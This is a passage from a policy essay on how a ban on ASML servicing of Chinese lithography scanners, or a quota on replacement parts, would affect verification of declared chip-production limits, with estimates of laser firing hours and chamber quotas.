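Continued service could also speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues that allied servicing helps China advance its own immersion tools, which are not yet ready for production, and that existing US rules could already limit that servicing. Local engineers may learn by working alongside the manufacturer's staff. Fabs with reliable ASML machines can also spare time to test a Chinese one.

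An anonymous engineer who reports 30 years in lithography makes the most detailed argument that a ban would backfire. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026) estimates that China has about 350 immersion scanners, worth over $25 billion. If ASML had to stop servicing them, the engineer argues, a Chinese toolmaker could take over the work and copy the machines part by part. The engineer considers the machines' operating data even more valuable, because ASML uses it to improve each new design.

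Gilli and colleagues doubt that taking machines apart teaches a country how to make the parts work together as a system. Their doubt applies less to operating data, which would show how the parts behave together over years of production. But China already has the machines, and nothing physical stops it from opening one today. Fabs probably hold back because they risk losing ASML's support for the rest of their scanners, and a ban would remove that risk. I have seen no measurement that would settle how much a Chinese toolmaker could learn.

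The engineer also writes that even the fabs cannot see this data. If so, a host would find it hard to falsify a record that it cannot read. But a Chinese service company that learned to read the data could probably learn to alter it.

### What a verifier would lose

A full ban would end most of the records that depend on the maker, but not all of the evidence.

| Evidence | After a full service ban |
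|---|---|
| Maker's remote copy of the pulse count | Ends with the last reading |
| Work orders and service reports | End |
| Laser invoices based on pulses | End |
| Worn parts returned to the maker | End, unless the host gives them to inspectors |
| Maker's list of past deliveries | Remains, and helps to check the opening inventory |
| Customs data | Remain, but miss domestic parts |
| Inspectors' own pulse counters | Continue, if the host allows them |

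A ban would make one kind of evidence simpler. A genuine laser chamber made after the cutoff could not lawfully enter a covered fab, so a single serial number could prove a violation without any statistics. However, the violation would be smuggling rather than an overrun, and the serial number would be very weak evidence of how many hours the scanner had run.

Makers could preserve some evidence by recording each scanner's pulse count and main serial numbers on their last visit. If they returned when the Act expired, a second reading would show how many pulses the scanner had fired in between. This would work only if nobody had reset or replaced the counter, and the total would not be available until five years later.

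People who want a ban mainly to limit chip production might accept these losses, since a scanner that cannot run does not need checking. But in the DUV example, the host declares 1,000 firing hours for each laser and could fire it for 2,190, so a ban would have to cut the possible hours by more than 54 percent to make an overrun impossible. If it cuts them by 30 percent, the host can still fire each laser for 1,533 hours, an overrun of about half, and the verifier has lost the records that might have revealed it.

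A ban on servicing would hurt production most while fabs lack spares and trained staff, and less as they find replacements. But ASML's service records would stop at once and might never resume, because a host that had learned to manage without ASML would have little reason to invite it back.

Continued service also lets other countries threaten to suspend parts and visits if a verifier finds an overrun. They can't make that threat under a permanent ban, because parts and visits have already stopped.

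This doesn't settle whether the United States should pass the MATCH Act now. No agreement on declared hours exists, so today's service records don't help any verifier, while ASML's visits keep Chinese scanners productive. A servicing ban would begin to conflict with verification if the United States and China started negotiating limits. If the American government expected such talks, it would have a reason to let servicing continue, or at least to require the makers to save their records before they left.

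### Service under a quota

An agreement could allow servicing but limit the maker to supplying only as many of the parts that wear out as the declared hours require. The Dutch and American governments could enforce this limit through export licenses. Engineers would keep visiting, worn parts would keep coming back, and a host without a hidden stock of parts would find it hard to run its machines much longer than declared.

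It is hard to decide how many extra chambers a quota should allow for bad luck. The same host's 20 scanners need about 11 chambers a year for their declared use. If chambers fail at random, a quota of 17 would leave an honest fab short in about 3 percent of years. But it would also let a dishonest fab run each laser for about 1,570 hours, 57 percent more than declared.

A stricter version would set the quota at 11 and release another chamber only when the host returned one that had failed early. The maker would compare the returned chamber's wear with the pulse count before sending a replacement. This would leave less room for an overrun but cause some delays for honest hosts. The quota should exclude circuit boards, pumps and other parts that fail mostly by chance, since limiting them would penalize hosts for bad luck and provide little evidence of how many hours the machine had run.

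A quota would not cover parts that the host had already hoarded, and like a ban, it would push the host toward domestic copies, though probably less strongly. China might also object to foreign governments rationing maintenance of its factories. It would be more likely to accept a quota if the agreement fixed the amount in advance and guaranteed delivery, so that nobody could cut it during an unrelated dispute. ASML would also need legal protection. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

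The nearest existing arrangement covers the Chinese memory fabs of Samsung and SK Hynix. Until the end of 2025, the two companies had standing US permission to bring in American equipment. The United States replaced this with annual approvals starting in 2026. In September 2025, journalists reported that under the proposal the companies would state exact quantities of restricted equipment, parts and materials in yearly requests. The approvals do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether they list parts item by item.

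Even an itemized approval would show only what a fab may import, not what it used. To serve as evidence of running time, it would need a matching year-end report from the maker on the parts fitted in each machine. Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing fabs would be good places to try this, because they would be exempt from the MATCH Act as introduced and the makers could keep servicing them. The makers' records could then show how many parts a DUV scanner normally uses in a year.
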